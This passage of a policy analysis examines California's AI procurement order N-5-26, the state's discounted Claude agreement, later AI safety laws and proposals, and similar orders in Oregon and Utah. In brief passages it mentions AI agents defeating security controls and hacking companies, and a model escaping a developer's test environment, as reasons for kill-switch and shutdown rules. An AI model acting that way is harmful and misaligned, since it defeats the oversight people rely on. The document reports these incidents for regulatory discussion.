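The State CISO's review of new supply chain designations had no deadline. Newsom also allowed the CISO to review "other federal procurement changes" and suggest a response if they improperly restrict purchasing. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term might qualify for this review if developers began removing safeguards from the models they sell to everyone. The state could also keep such a review internal.

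Advice to the governor was due on 28 July, and a finished certification would control access only to state contracts. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026) had predicted a much larger effect, forecasting that on that date the standards would "start gating access" to the world's fourth-largest economy.

The parts of the order that encouraged the state to use more AI had more visible results. In August, the Governor of California (2026) announced a cyber defense program with an AI Cybersecurity Officer in every state agency, and said it built on the 2023 and 2026 orders. Newsom had also told agencies in March to give employees access to vetted AI tools, which the Claude agreement did.

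### The Claude agreement

On 29 June Newsom announced that every state agency could choose to buy Claude at half the usual price per seat. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (2026), Anthropic also provides free training for employees and technical help from its developers, and offers the same terms to cities and counties.

Several departments were already using Claude. The state had used it to develop Poppy, an AI assistant for its own employees, and to help run Engaged California, an online forum where residents discuss policy. CDT and the Office of Emergency Services use Claude to find and patch flaws in state software. The Department of Motor Vehicles uses it in customer service, and the Department of Health Care Services, the country's largest Medicaid agency, uses it for internal work.

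StateScoop's *California agencies get access to Anthropic's AI tools at half price* (2026) noted that Maryland had announced a similar deal with Anthropic in 2025, although Newsom's office called California's partnership "first-of-its-kind". California and Texas were the first two states to join a $15 million Anthropic program that gives state and local governments Claude credits for cyber defense. Texas has a Republican government, so working with Anthropic was not just a Democratic protest against the Pentagon.

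Agencies buy Claude through the California Department of Technology's (CDT's) Statewide Information Technology Shared Services (SITeS) contracts. CDT negotiates one contract with a vendor, and a department or city then orders from it with a standard form instead of negotiating its own. CDT's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* limits these contracts to "general office productivity" tools, for tasks such as drafting, summarizing, translating and scheduling.

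The state's documents do not support the claim that the agreement came out of Newsom's March order, though The Next Web's *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price* (2026) describes it as the first major commercial deal to do so. CDT's notice on the shared contracts cites Newsom's 2023 order on generative AI and his 2025 order on government efficiency, but not the March order, N-5-26. The June press release mentions the March order only as background near the end, where it claims that the order had "strengthened civil rights and privacy" in the state's AI purchasing. At that point, DGS and CDT still had a month to propose the certifications meant to strengthen those protections.

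### What protects residents under the agreement

Most of the safeguards the state has described are duties of the agencies using Claude. StateScoop reported that agencies remain responsible for accuracy, transparency and privacy, and that the state will evaluate each use under its existing AI policies. The amount of scrutiny each use gets depends on how risky the agency thinks it is.

Suppose an analyst in a state department uses Claude to shorten a memo about parking. The department completes a risk assessment, rates the use as low risk and keeps the form in its files. Under CDT's notice, departments should not send in low-risk assessments. A few months later, a colleague pastes in notes from food assistance cases and asks Claude which families are probably being overpaid. The department should now rate the use as moderate or high risk, send CDT a new assessment and wait for its review.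 For a high-risk use, it must also consult CDT. But CDT will learn of the change only if the department recognizes that the use has changed.

Departments have missed such risks before. California officials reported in 2025 that the state used no high-risk automated systems, but a year later they found six (Johnson, 2026, *California admits using high-risk AI*). The state had failed to report some of them the first time. The state's reports concern decision systems rather than office assistants, but they also relied on departments to classify their own software correctly.

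The discount also applies to cities and counties, which the state's risk rules do not cover. CDT only "encouraged" them to assess the risks before buying, so a county welfare office could use Claude on case files without completing the state's risk form.

The public announcements do not describe any promise by Anthropic about bias, surveillance or misuse. The contract may still include some protections. CDT's notice requires buyers to follow the state's contracting rules, and California's model terms make vendors liable for harmful hallucinations and restrict training on state data. But those terms are older than N-5-26, so they would not show that Anthropic agreed to anything because of the order.

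### Price or protections

State officials mostly described the agreement as a good deal on software. In the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), its director, Chris Given, spoke of using the state's purchasing power to get new tools "fast and for the best price". Tiffany Angulo, who oversees technology procurement there, said departments could now focus on using the tools "instead of navigating a lengthy procurement process". In March, Newsom had called the same purchasing power a tool for shaping the market.

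The agreement's defenders have a reasonable case. Government Operations Secretary Nick Maduros said state employees need the best modern tools to serve Californians well, and Newsom said AI should help employees rather than replace them. A single contract also spares dozens of departments from bargaining separately. If California wanted to reward a company for refusing to allow mass surveillance, Anthropic was an obvious choice, because it had risked its military business by refusing.

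Given's account makes it doubtful that the state chose Anthropic for that reason. He told Politico that the Pentagon's supply chain designation "just didn't come up" in the contract negotiations, according to The Next Web. State officials may have considered the designation separately, though section 2 did not require them to, because Hegseth had made it before Newsom signed the order. They could also reasonably have decided that a dispute over weapons and surveillance had little to do with drafting memos. Still, Given leads the department that employs the State CISO, the official Newsom had chosen to examine such designations.

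The Washington Examiner's *Newsom bets California government on Trump-scrutinized Anthropic AI* presented the deal as a gamble on a company under federal pressure, noting that the Trump administration had also moved to restrict the rollout of Anthropic's most advanced models. If federal officials force Anthropic to withdraw a model that California depends on, guidance from the State CISO will not restore the state's access. Section 2 deals with federal advice about whom to buy from and cannot protect a vendor from federal orders.

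The timing of the deal is harder to defend. A customer usually has the most bargaining power before it signs, and California was offering Anthropic access to every state agency and local government. In return, CDT could have asked the company to answer draft certification questions. N-5-26 does not reopen existing contracts, so the state may now have to wait for an amendment or renewal. By then, departments may have built their work around Claude, which would make a threat to leave less believable.

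The shared contract could also make stronger protections easier to introduce. CDT would have to request a certification, but adding it to one agreement could cover every department, city and county that orders through it, even though N-5-26 does not govern local governments' own purchases. That would be a much faster way to use the state's buying power than changing hundreds of separate contracts.

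The agreement is about as legally safe as a state purchase can be. Private companies routinely negotiate volume discounts, so a court would have little reason to consider this discount a form of regulation. But a lower price gives Anthropic no reason to treat its other customers differently.

### From purchasing to direct regulation

In September, Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 11 September 2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which would assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, who check whether systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence and integrity.

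A week later, on 18 September, Newsom signed N-9-26 to speed up both laws. GovOps must publish the application rules for verification organizations by 1 May 2027, and it has until 1 December 2027 to do the initial work on the auditor law. Newsom also asked GovOps to study the feasibility of four changes to state law:

- placing verification organizations inside the labs of large frontier developers to carry out periodic audits
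- having such an organization verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of the safety incidents that developers must report, so that it covers loss of control

The order marked a change for Newsom, who had vetoed tougher AI rules two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Newsom explained the change by citing recent revelations about people apparently trying to make bioweapons with AI products and about AI agents defeating security controls and hacking other companies. He also blamed the president and congressional leaders for failing to act.

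Purchasing power is poorly suited to dangers of this kind. If a model escapes from a developer's test environment, the developer may not have sold it yet, so the state would have no contract to enforce. The developer that worries California most may also never have bid for a state contract.

GovOps had 59 days to advise Newsom on these questions, about half the time he gave agencies under N-5-26. He released its report on 18 November, two days after the deadline. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), GovOps recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Under its proposals, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which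 an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These recommendations go beyond Newsom's four questions, which concerned frontier models and their developers. The proposed baseline would apply to every AI company. Depending on how legislators define that term, it could include Tamarack even if Tamarack only adapted another developer's model.

The published reactions were enthusiastic, though many came from a release by the governor's office. Bullock, who works on policy at LawAI, called the report "excellent", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special legislative session or use his existing powers. However, the White House's argument for uniform national rules is strongest against this kind of proposal, because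 the proposal would affect how developers train their models.

Newsom also signed laws on subjects close to those in N-5-26. One requires companies that build AI tools for clinical decisions to make reasonable efforts against bias that they know about or could foresee, and another prohibits deleting digital watermarks, according to Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The bias law applies even to developers that don't sell to the state, whereas the March order might someday require medical software vendors to describe their bias policies to win state contracts.

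### Why the purchasing exemption does not cover these measures

The National Framework's exemption preserves requirements for a state's own use of AI, and most of N-5-26 consists of such requirements. The exemption does not cover a safety standard for every AI company, since that would apply even to a developer that sells only to banks. The November proposals would also regulate AI development, which the White House wants to bar states from doing.

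| California measure | Whom it covers | Within the purchasing exemption? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifications under N-5-26 | Companies seeking state contracts | Yes for the product on offer, doubtful for the whole company | No published recommendations |
| Claude agreement | Anthropic and the governments that buy from it | Yes | In effect |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organizations and AI auditors | No | Signed, with work due in 2027 |
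| Baseline standards and testing | All AI companies | No | Recommended to the governor |
| Emergency shutdown and cap on self-improvement | Developers of dangerous models | No | Recommended to the governor |

Congress would still have to pass an override to invalidate measures outside the exemption, and the override's wording would determine which ones survive. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state requirements for audits, risk disclosures and incident reports, which cover most of what Newsom asked GovOps to study. It does not clearly bar an emergency shutdown power, so the most drastic proposal might survive even if the milder ones do not. A developer could still argue that the shutdown power conflicts with federal policy, especially if Congress gave federal officials their own power to block unsafe models.

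A developer could also challenge a shutdown order under existing law. Developers usually run the same model for users across the country, so turning it off for Californians might turn it off for everyone. The developer would probably argue that the order burdened interstate commerce excessively. California would answer that it was treating all developers alike in an emergency.

California could use purchasing as a fallback for some of these rules. If it required every large developer to have its safety tests verified, and Congress overrode that requirement but exempted state procurement, DGS could still ask developers seeking state contracts for a report from an organization approved under SB 813. This would also improve the certifications, which currently rely on vendors' descriptions of their own safeguards. It would not affect developers that don't want state contracts.

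### The order under the next governor

Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, will succeed him after defeating the Republican Steve Hilton in November, as CBS News (2026) projected. Becerra does not appear to have taken a public position on N-5-26.

Becerra became more supportive of AI regulation during the fall. On the day Newsom signed N-9-26, neither Becerra nor Hilton had committed to firm AI safety policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). In November, after the election, Becerra welcomed the GovOps report and promised to move quickly on legislation in January. He said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust comes from verification, "not pinky promises". He was talking about developers in general, but his criticism also applies to section 1 of N-5-26, under which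 vendors would attest to their own safeguards.

Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that in early December Newsom planned another executive order to help agencies put new AI safety laws into effect faster, though the legislature had not yet passed them. Agencies can prepare forms, hire staff and draft rules in advance, but they will need statutory authority to impose new duties on private companies.

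Becerra could rescind N-5-26 by signing another order, without a vote in the legislature. Because the order creates no enforceable rights, nobody could rely on it in court to keep it in force. Becerra might not need to rescind it, because the certifications will not take effect if the governor never acts on the recommendations.

The September laws are more secure than the executive orders because only the legislature can repeal them. If Becerra rescinded N-9-26, GovOps would no longer have to meet Newsom's deadlines, but it would still have to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405. If he rescinded N-5-26, DGS would have no comparable duty to create a certification.

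Bloomberg Government's commentary called the March order "harder to unwind than policy". That could become true of a certification once vendors had signed contracts containing it, because a new governor cannot cancel the vendors' promises just by revoking the order. As of early December, the Claude agreement was the purchasing commitment most likely to survive the change of governor. Becerra could renegotiate it to seek protections as well as a discount, or ask the legislature for a purchasing law like SB 892, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

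## Whether other states follow and whether vendors change

Newsom's order could outlast his term if other states copy it or if vendors apply California's terms to all their customers. Commentators predicted both in the spring of 2026, often together. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because either could come true without the other.

Three weeks after Newsom signed the order, Cat Casey, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, predicted in a Bloomberg Government commentary that other governments would copy it. Casey reasoned that any government with a budget and an AI vendor could use the same method, and that Newsom had published the blueprint. Casey wrote that the result might soon be "50 states with 50 procurement standards pulling in different directions".

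More commentators predicted that vendors would change. Casey thought they could not afford to give up California's business. In Pillsbury's analysis, Michael Rizzo and Mary Buxton expected California's terms to affect companies' AI policies "on a national or global level", because the state is one of the world's largest buyers of technology services. In *California to bar AI vendors that can't prove bias safeguards* (2026), Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint Research said that California wanted to set "a benchmark for de facto AI standards".

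### What other states have done

Many states had rules on government AI before Newsom signed N-5-26. In 2025 alone, 38 states enacted roughly 100 AI laws, and state agencies' use of AI was a common subject (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026, *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*). WashU Law's *Government Use of AI* reports that Connecticut bars its agencies from using AI systems that discriminate unlawfully and requires state contracts to protect data privacy. It describes Maryland's SB 818 and New York's SB 7543, both from 2024, as more comprehensive.

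Republican governors were also active. Governor Mike Kehoe of Missouri ordered a framework for AI in state operations in *Executive Order 26-02*. Judging by its number, the order probably came early in 2026, before California's.

By early December, no other state appears to have issued a purchasing order that cites N-5-26. The 2018 net neutrality orders spread much faster, with New York following Montana within two days. Montana's order contained finished contract terms that another governor could quickly copy. Newsom's order requested recommendations, and DGS and CDT have not published any, so Casey's "blueprint" still lacks the contract terms that another state would most need.

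Oregon came closest to following California. On 23 September Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, signed Executive Order 26-26, on "responsible" AI procurement standards for state government. The order directs Oregon's chief information officer to develop criteria for adequate third-party safety review and to assess whether the state could require a "kill switch" for frontier models (Whole Community News, *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight*, 2026). The standards would cover the executive branch (Porter, *Gov. Tina Kotek orders new AI safety standards for Oregon state agencies*, 2026). The chief information officer has 90 days to propose how to carry out the order, and Kotek must reconsider every three months whether it is still needed.

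Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, signed an order on 6 October that focuses on how agencies use AI. None of the duties described in KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* (2026) falls on vendors. The state's Department of Government Operations must set up safeguards against cyberattacks and rogue AI agents, and other officials must design AI training for every state employee. Agencies must look into having people review automated decisions that affect individual rights, and must be open about AI's role in decisions.

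| | California, N-5-26 | Oregon, EO 26-26 | Utah's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in 2026 | 30 March | 23 September | 6 October |
| Main concerns | Illegal content, bias, civil rights | Safety of frontier models | Training, cybersecurity, human review |
| Proposed check on vendors | Vendors explain their own policies | Third-party review | None in the published account |
| Next step | Recommendations were due 28 July; none published | Proposal due 22 December | Agencies carry out their assigned duties |

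Utah's order could still affect what vendors sell. If Utah required a person to review every denial of food assistance, its agencies would need software that can pass a case to an employee. Tamarack would have to add that feature to its chatbot to win a contract there, even though Utah had not asked it to certify anything.

Oregon's order is closer to N-9-26, which Newsom signed five days earlier, than to N-5-26. Kotek applied the ideas of independent verification and a kill switch through state purchasing, while Newsom was considering them for the laws that bind developers.

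Oregon may have copied California, but the two governors may also have been reacting to the same news. The California Governor's Office cited the security incidents that prompted N-9-26 and industry leaders who wanted slower development. Kotek's office gave similar reasons, as did the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Order 22* (2026), which created a rapid-response AI task force and a program of data center standards. Kotek's announcement does not mention California and presents the new standards as an extension of Oregon's own AI rules, which include a state policy on managing risks such as bias and threats to privacy.

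Other states may decide that they do not need purchasing rules, because a state that can still regulate every AI company has less reason to regulate only its suppliers. Babwah Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that more than half of the states had together enacted over 100 new AI laws by 1 July, despite the Trump administration's efforts to stop them. States may also consider purchasing rules without adopting them. Florida's legislators considered AI procurement in 2026 but did not enact a comprehensive framework for government AI, according to FSU College of Law's *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

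Casey's prediction could still come true. If Congress overrode most state AI laws but exempted state purchasing, many states would probably set AI rules through their contracts because they would have few other options. They could then copy Oregon's proposal or a published California certification.

### How one contract can serve many states

A contract term can spread to other states without a new law or order, because states often buy together. In cooperative purchasing, one state runs the competition among vendors and negotiates a contract that other governments can use without running their own competition. The National Association of State Procurement Officials often organizes these purchases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026).

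Suppose California leads such a purchase of benefits chatbots and requires each bidder to report how often its chatbot gives wrong answers in Spanish. Tamarack wins, and Nevada then joins the contract to get the same chatbot without spending a year on its own competition. Nevada gets a chatbot that Tamarack has tested in Spanish, although no Nevada official asked for the test.

Joining states can usually add their own terms, and some might object to California's. A Florida agency would have little reason to remove a question about Spanish error rates, since many Floridians speak Spanish, but it might well refuse a contract that required vendors to explain how they protect "human autonomy". Narrow terms about the product are therefore more likely to spread, and California could also defend them most easily in court.

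Cooperative purchasing can also spread weak contract terms. The Federation of American Scientists warns that it can lock many governments into the same contract, and some AI contracts last a decade or more. If the lead state doesn't ask vendors about bias, the states that join the contract may never do so either.

In the federation's analysis, Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari identified more than 1,000 state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability.

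These percentages measure how often contracts mention a subject, not how well they address it. One sentence that lets a state end a contract over discriminatory results may matter more than a long statement of principles. Many of the contracts may also predate the AI terms that California introduced in 2025. Still, the figures suggest that Casey's fear of fifty conflicting standards was premature, since most states were asking vendors for very little.

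Kim and Kesari recommend standard AI clauses, closer review of riskier purchases, and a fact sheet from every AI vendor before a state awards or renews a contract. California had already tried a fact sheet, the STD 1000 form, which it later retired.

### What a state contract is worth

Whether vendors change for California depends partly on how much money they would lose by refusing. The median state AI contract is worth about $1 million, according to the federation's analysis of more than 600 contracts collected by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group.

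That is a small amount for a large developer. If California signed 100 contracts of that size with one company, they would total $100 million. The largest AI developers each have more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, so this would be less than 1% of one year's sales, and an even smaller share if the contracts ran for several years.

Anthropic risked a Pentagon agreement worth up to 200 times the median state contract rather than drop its two limits on military use. That makes Casey's claim that vendors cannot afford to walk away from California doubtful for the largest developers.

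The claim is more convincing for companies that specialize in government work. If Tamarack had $5 million in yearly sales, a one-year state contract worth $1 million would be a fifth of its business, so it would probably accept almost any certification it could honestly sign. California therefore has the most influence over small suppliers, while the developers whose models those suppliers use can more easily refuse its terms.

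California could reach those developers indirectly. Tamarack cannot explain how someone else's model was trained without asking the developer. If thirty chatbot companies asked a developer the same question, the developer would probably write one answer and give it to all of them, including those that sell nothing to California.

### Lessons from green buildings

California's own cities provide some evidence that government purchasing can change a private market. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied cities that had required green construction for municipal buildings. The rules did not apply to private developers, so the study examined whether those developers nevertheless became more likely to use LEED, a voluntary standard that awards buildings points for features such as energy efficiency.

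Simcoe and Toffel found that the city rules increased private use of LEED and led more local building professionals to become accredited in it. Cities that adopt such rules may already have greener residents and developers, so they matched adopting cities with similar cities that had no such rules and followed both groups over time. They also used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating a policy's effect from other influences.

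Their explanation is that green construction had a coordination problem. Architects had little reason to learn LEED until developers wanted it, and developers hesitated to ask for it until they could find architects who knew it. A city that needed a green library gave architects a reason to learn LEED, and private developers could then hire them.

The closest equivalent in AI would be auditors. If California required a bias audit for every benefits chatbot, more firms would learn to do these audits, and a bank could then hire one to check its own chatbot. The laws on verification organizations and AI auditors that Newsom signed in September could help because they set standards for these firms. A certification that vendors write themselves would create much less demand for auditors.

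LEED also had detailed published criteria and outside certification before the cities adopted it, so developers knew what they would have to build and could advertise the result to tenants. N-5-26 names broad subjects and has no criteria, so a vendor cannot yet tell a bank that it is "California certified". The study measured how many private projects adopted the standard, not how much energy they saved. Many AI companies could likewise adopt California's certification without making their products less biased.

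### How vendors might respond

Vendors are most likely to change a product everywhere when the change improves it for everyone and making it once is cheaper than maintaining two versions. Suppose Tamarack discovers, while preparing its answer for California, that its chatbot misreads dates written with the day before the month, as in Spanish. It would have no reason to fix the benefits chatbot and leave the error in the version it sells to banks. If the problem is in the model itself, the developer has an even stronger reason to make one change for everyone, because training a model twice is expensive.

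Pillsbury also expects certification to help companies win work elsewhere, and sees "no harm" in adopting whatever California recommends as best practice. Certification could be valuable to a little-known company. But "no harm" is an overstatement, because new tests cost money and a company that announces a practice and later drops it may have to explain itself to customers or a court.

Vendors are more likely to make separate versions when the contract term concerns instructions or filters, which they can change for one customer in minutes, or when another customer wants the opposite. Cleary Gottlieb advised clients to check whether their bias controls satisfy California "while minimizing the risk of federal scrutiny". A company that took this advice might keep a safeguard in the product it sells to California and leave it out of the one it sells to a federal agency.

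Contractors already face a similar conflict in their hiring. Morgan Lewis notes that since early 2025 the federal government has prohibited affirmative action and diversity practices among its contractors, while some states have continued to require them in their contracts. Companies may find it easier to separate AI products than hiring practices, because they can sell two versions of a chatbot but their human resources departments serve the whole company. If vendors can sell California a separate version, its terms on contested subjects are less likely to become a national standard.

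A vendor could also honestly sign the certification without changing anything, if the certification only required a description. Large developers already publish usage policies and safety documents, so their lawyers could take most of the answer from those. Unless DGS and CDT add a minimum standard, signing without changing anything would probably be the most common response.

Companies with little government business might decline to bid. A start-up that sells writing software to novelists would gain little from a state contract and might not want to explain its policies on detention and voting. If many good companies declined, California would pay more or get worse software. That is another reason for DGS to ask only questions relevant to the purchase.

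### The cost for small vendors

Shah warned that smaller vendors could face "a greater compliance burden to get 'California certified'". Much of the cost is the same whatever the company's size. If answering the state's questions takes $50,000 of staff and lawyers' time, that is 5% of the contract's value for Tamarack, which has one $1 million contract, but about 0.1% for a large company with forty such contracts. A rule meant to restrain powerful AI companies could therefore help them by discouraging smaller competitors.

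Shah also thought that a small vendor with the certification could expand abroad more smoothly. That would require foreign buyers to recognize the certification. The European Commission has its own model contract clauses for AI, updated in March 2025, which are still optional for public buyers. A vendor's answers for California might help it respond to a European buyer using those clauses, but the buyer would not have to accept the answers.

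California could reduce the burden more directly by letting a company answer once for all departments instead of once for each bid. It could also ask less of meeting-scheduling software than of a benefits chatbot, as it would under Kim and Kesari's proposal to review riskier purchases more closely. And it could accept a model developer's answers about training, so that Tamarack would not have to pay a lawyer to guess at them.

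### Whether attestations change anything

Skeptics have good reason to expect that companies will write reassuring answers and the state will file them without anyone checking, because N-5-26 provides for neither outside audits nor state tests. A careless vendor with a good lawyer might produce a better explanation than a careful vendor without one.

Pillsbury replies that the threat of fraud and false claims cases will keep companies vigilant. That threat is serious when a company's statement is specific. If Tamarack falsely attests that it tests every release in Spanish, an employee who knows could report it. But an attestation that Tamarack "takes bias seriously" would be hard to prove false, even for an employee who had watched managers ignore complaints.

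A better reply is that preparing an answer can change a company before anyone reads it. Someone at Tamarack has to ask who tests the chatbot and what they found, and the company may fix any problems it would be embarrassed to report. This effect is real but hard to measure, and it would be weaker at companies that left the whole task to their lawyers. Cleary Gottlieb advised clients to begin with a "privileged" inventory of their AI tools, prepared so that attorney-client privilege can protect its contents from disclosure. That is sensible legal advice and may encourage frank answers inside the company, but it could also keep the most useful findings from the state.

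California's later actions support the skeptic. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI praised the November GovOps report for combining government minimum standards with outside checks on whether companies meet them. Section 1 of N-5-26 includes neither the standards nor the checks.

Audits can fail too. Bullock, who praised the report in the same release, noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the verifiers. If vendors choose and pay them, they may prefer lenient ones. Audits would also add to the costs that worry small companies.

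A state department could avoid much of this expense by testing the product. Before awarding the benefits contract, it could give every bidder's chatbot the same 500 questions in English and Spanish and compare the answers with those of experienced caseworkers. Tamarack would have to improve its chatbot to score well, whatever it had written about its policies. Such a test would work less well for surveillance or voting, where the harm depends on what customers do after the sale.
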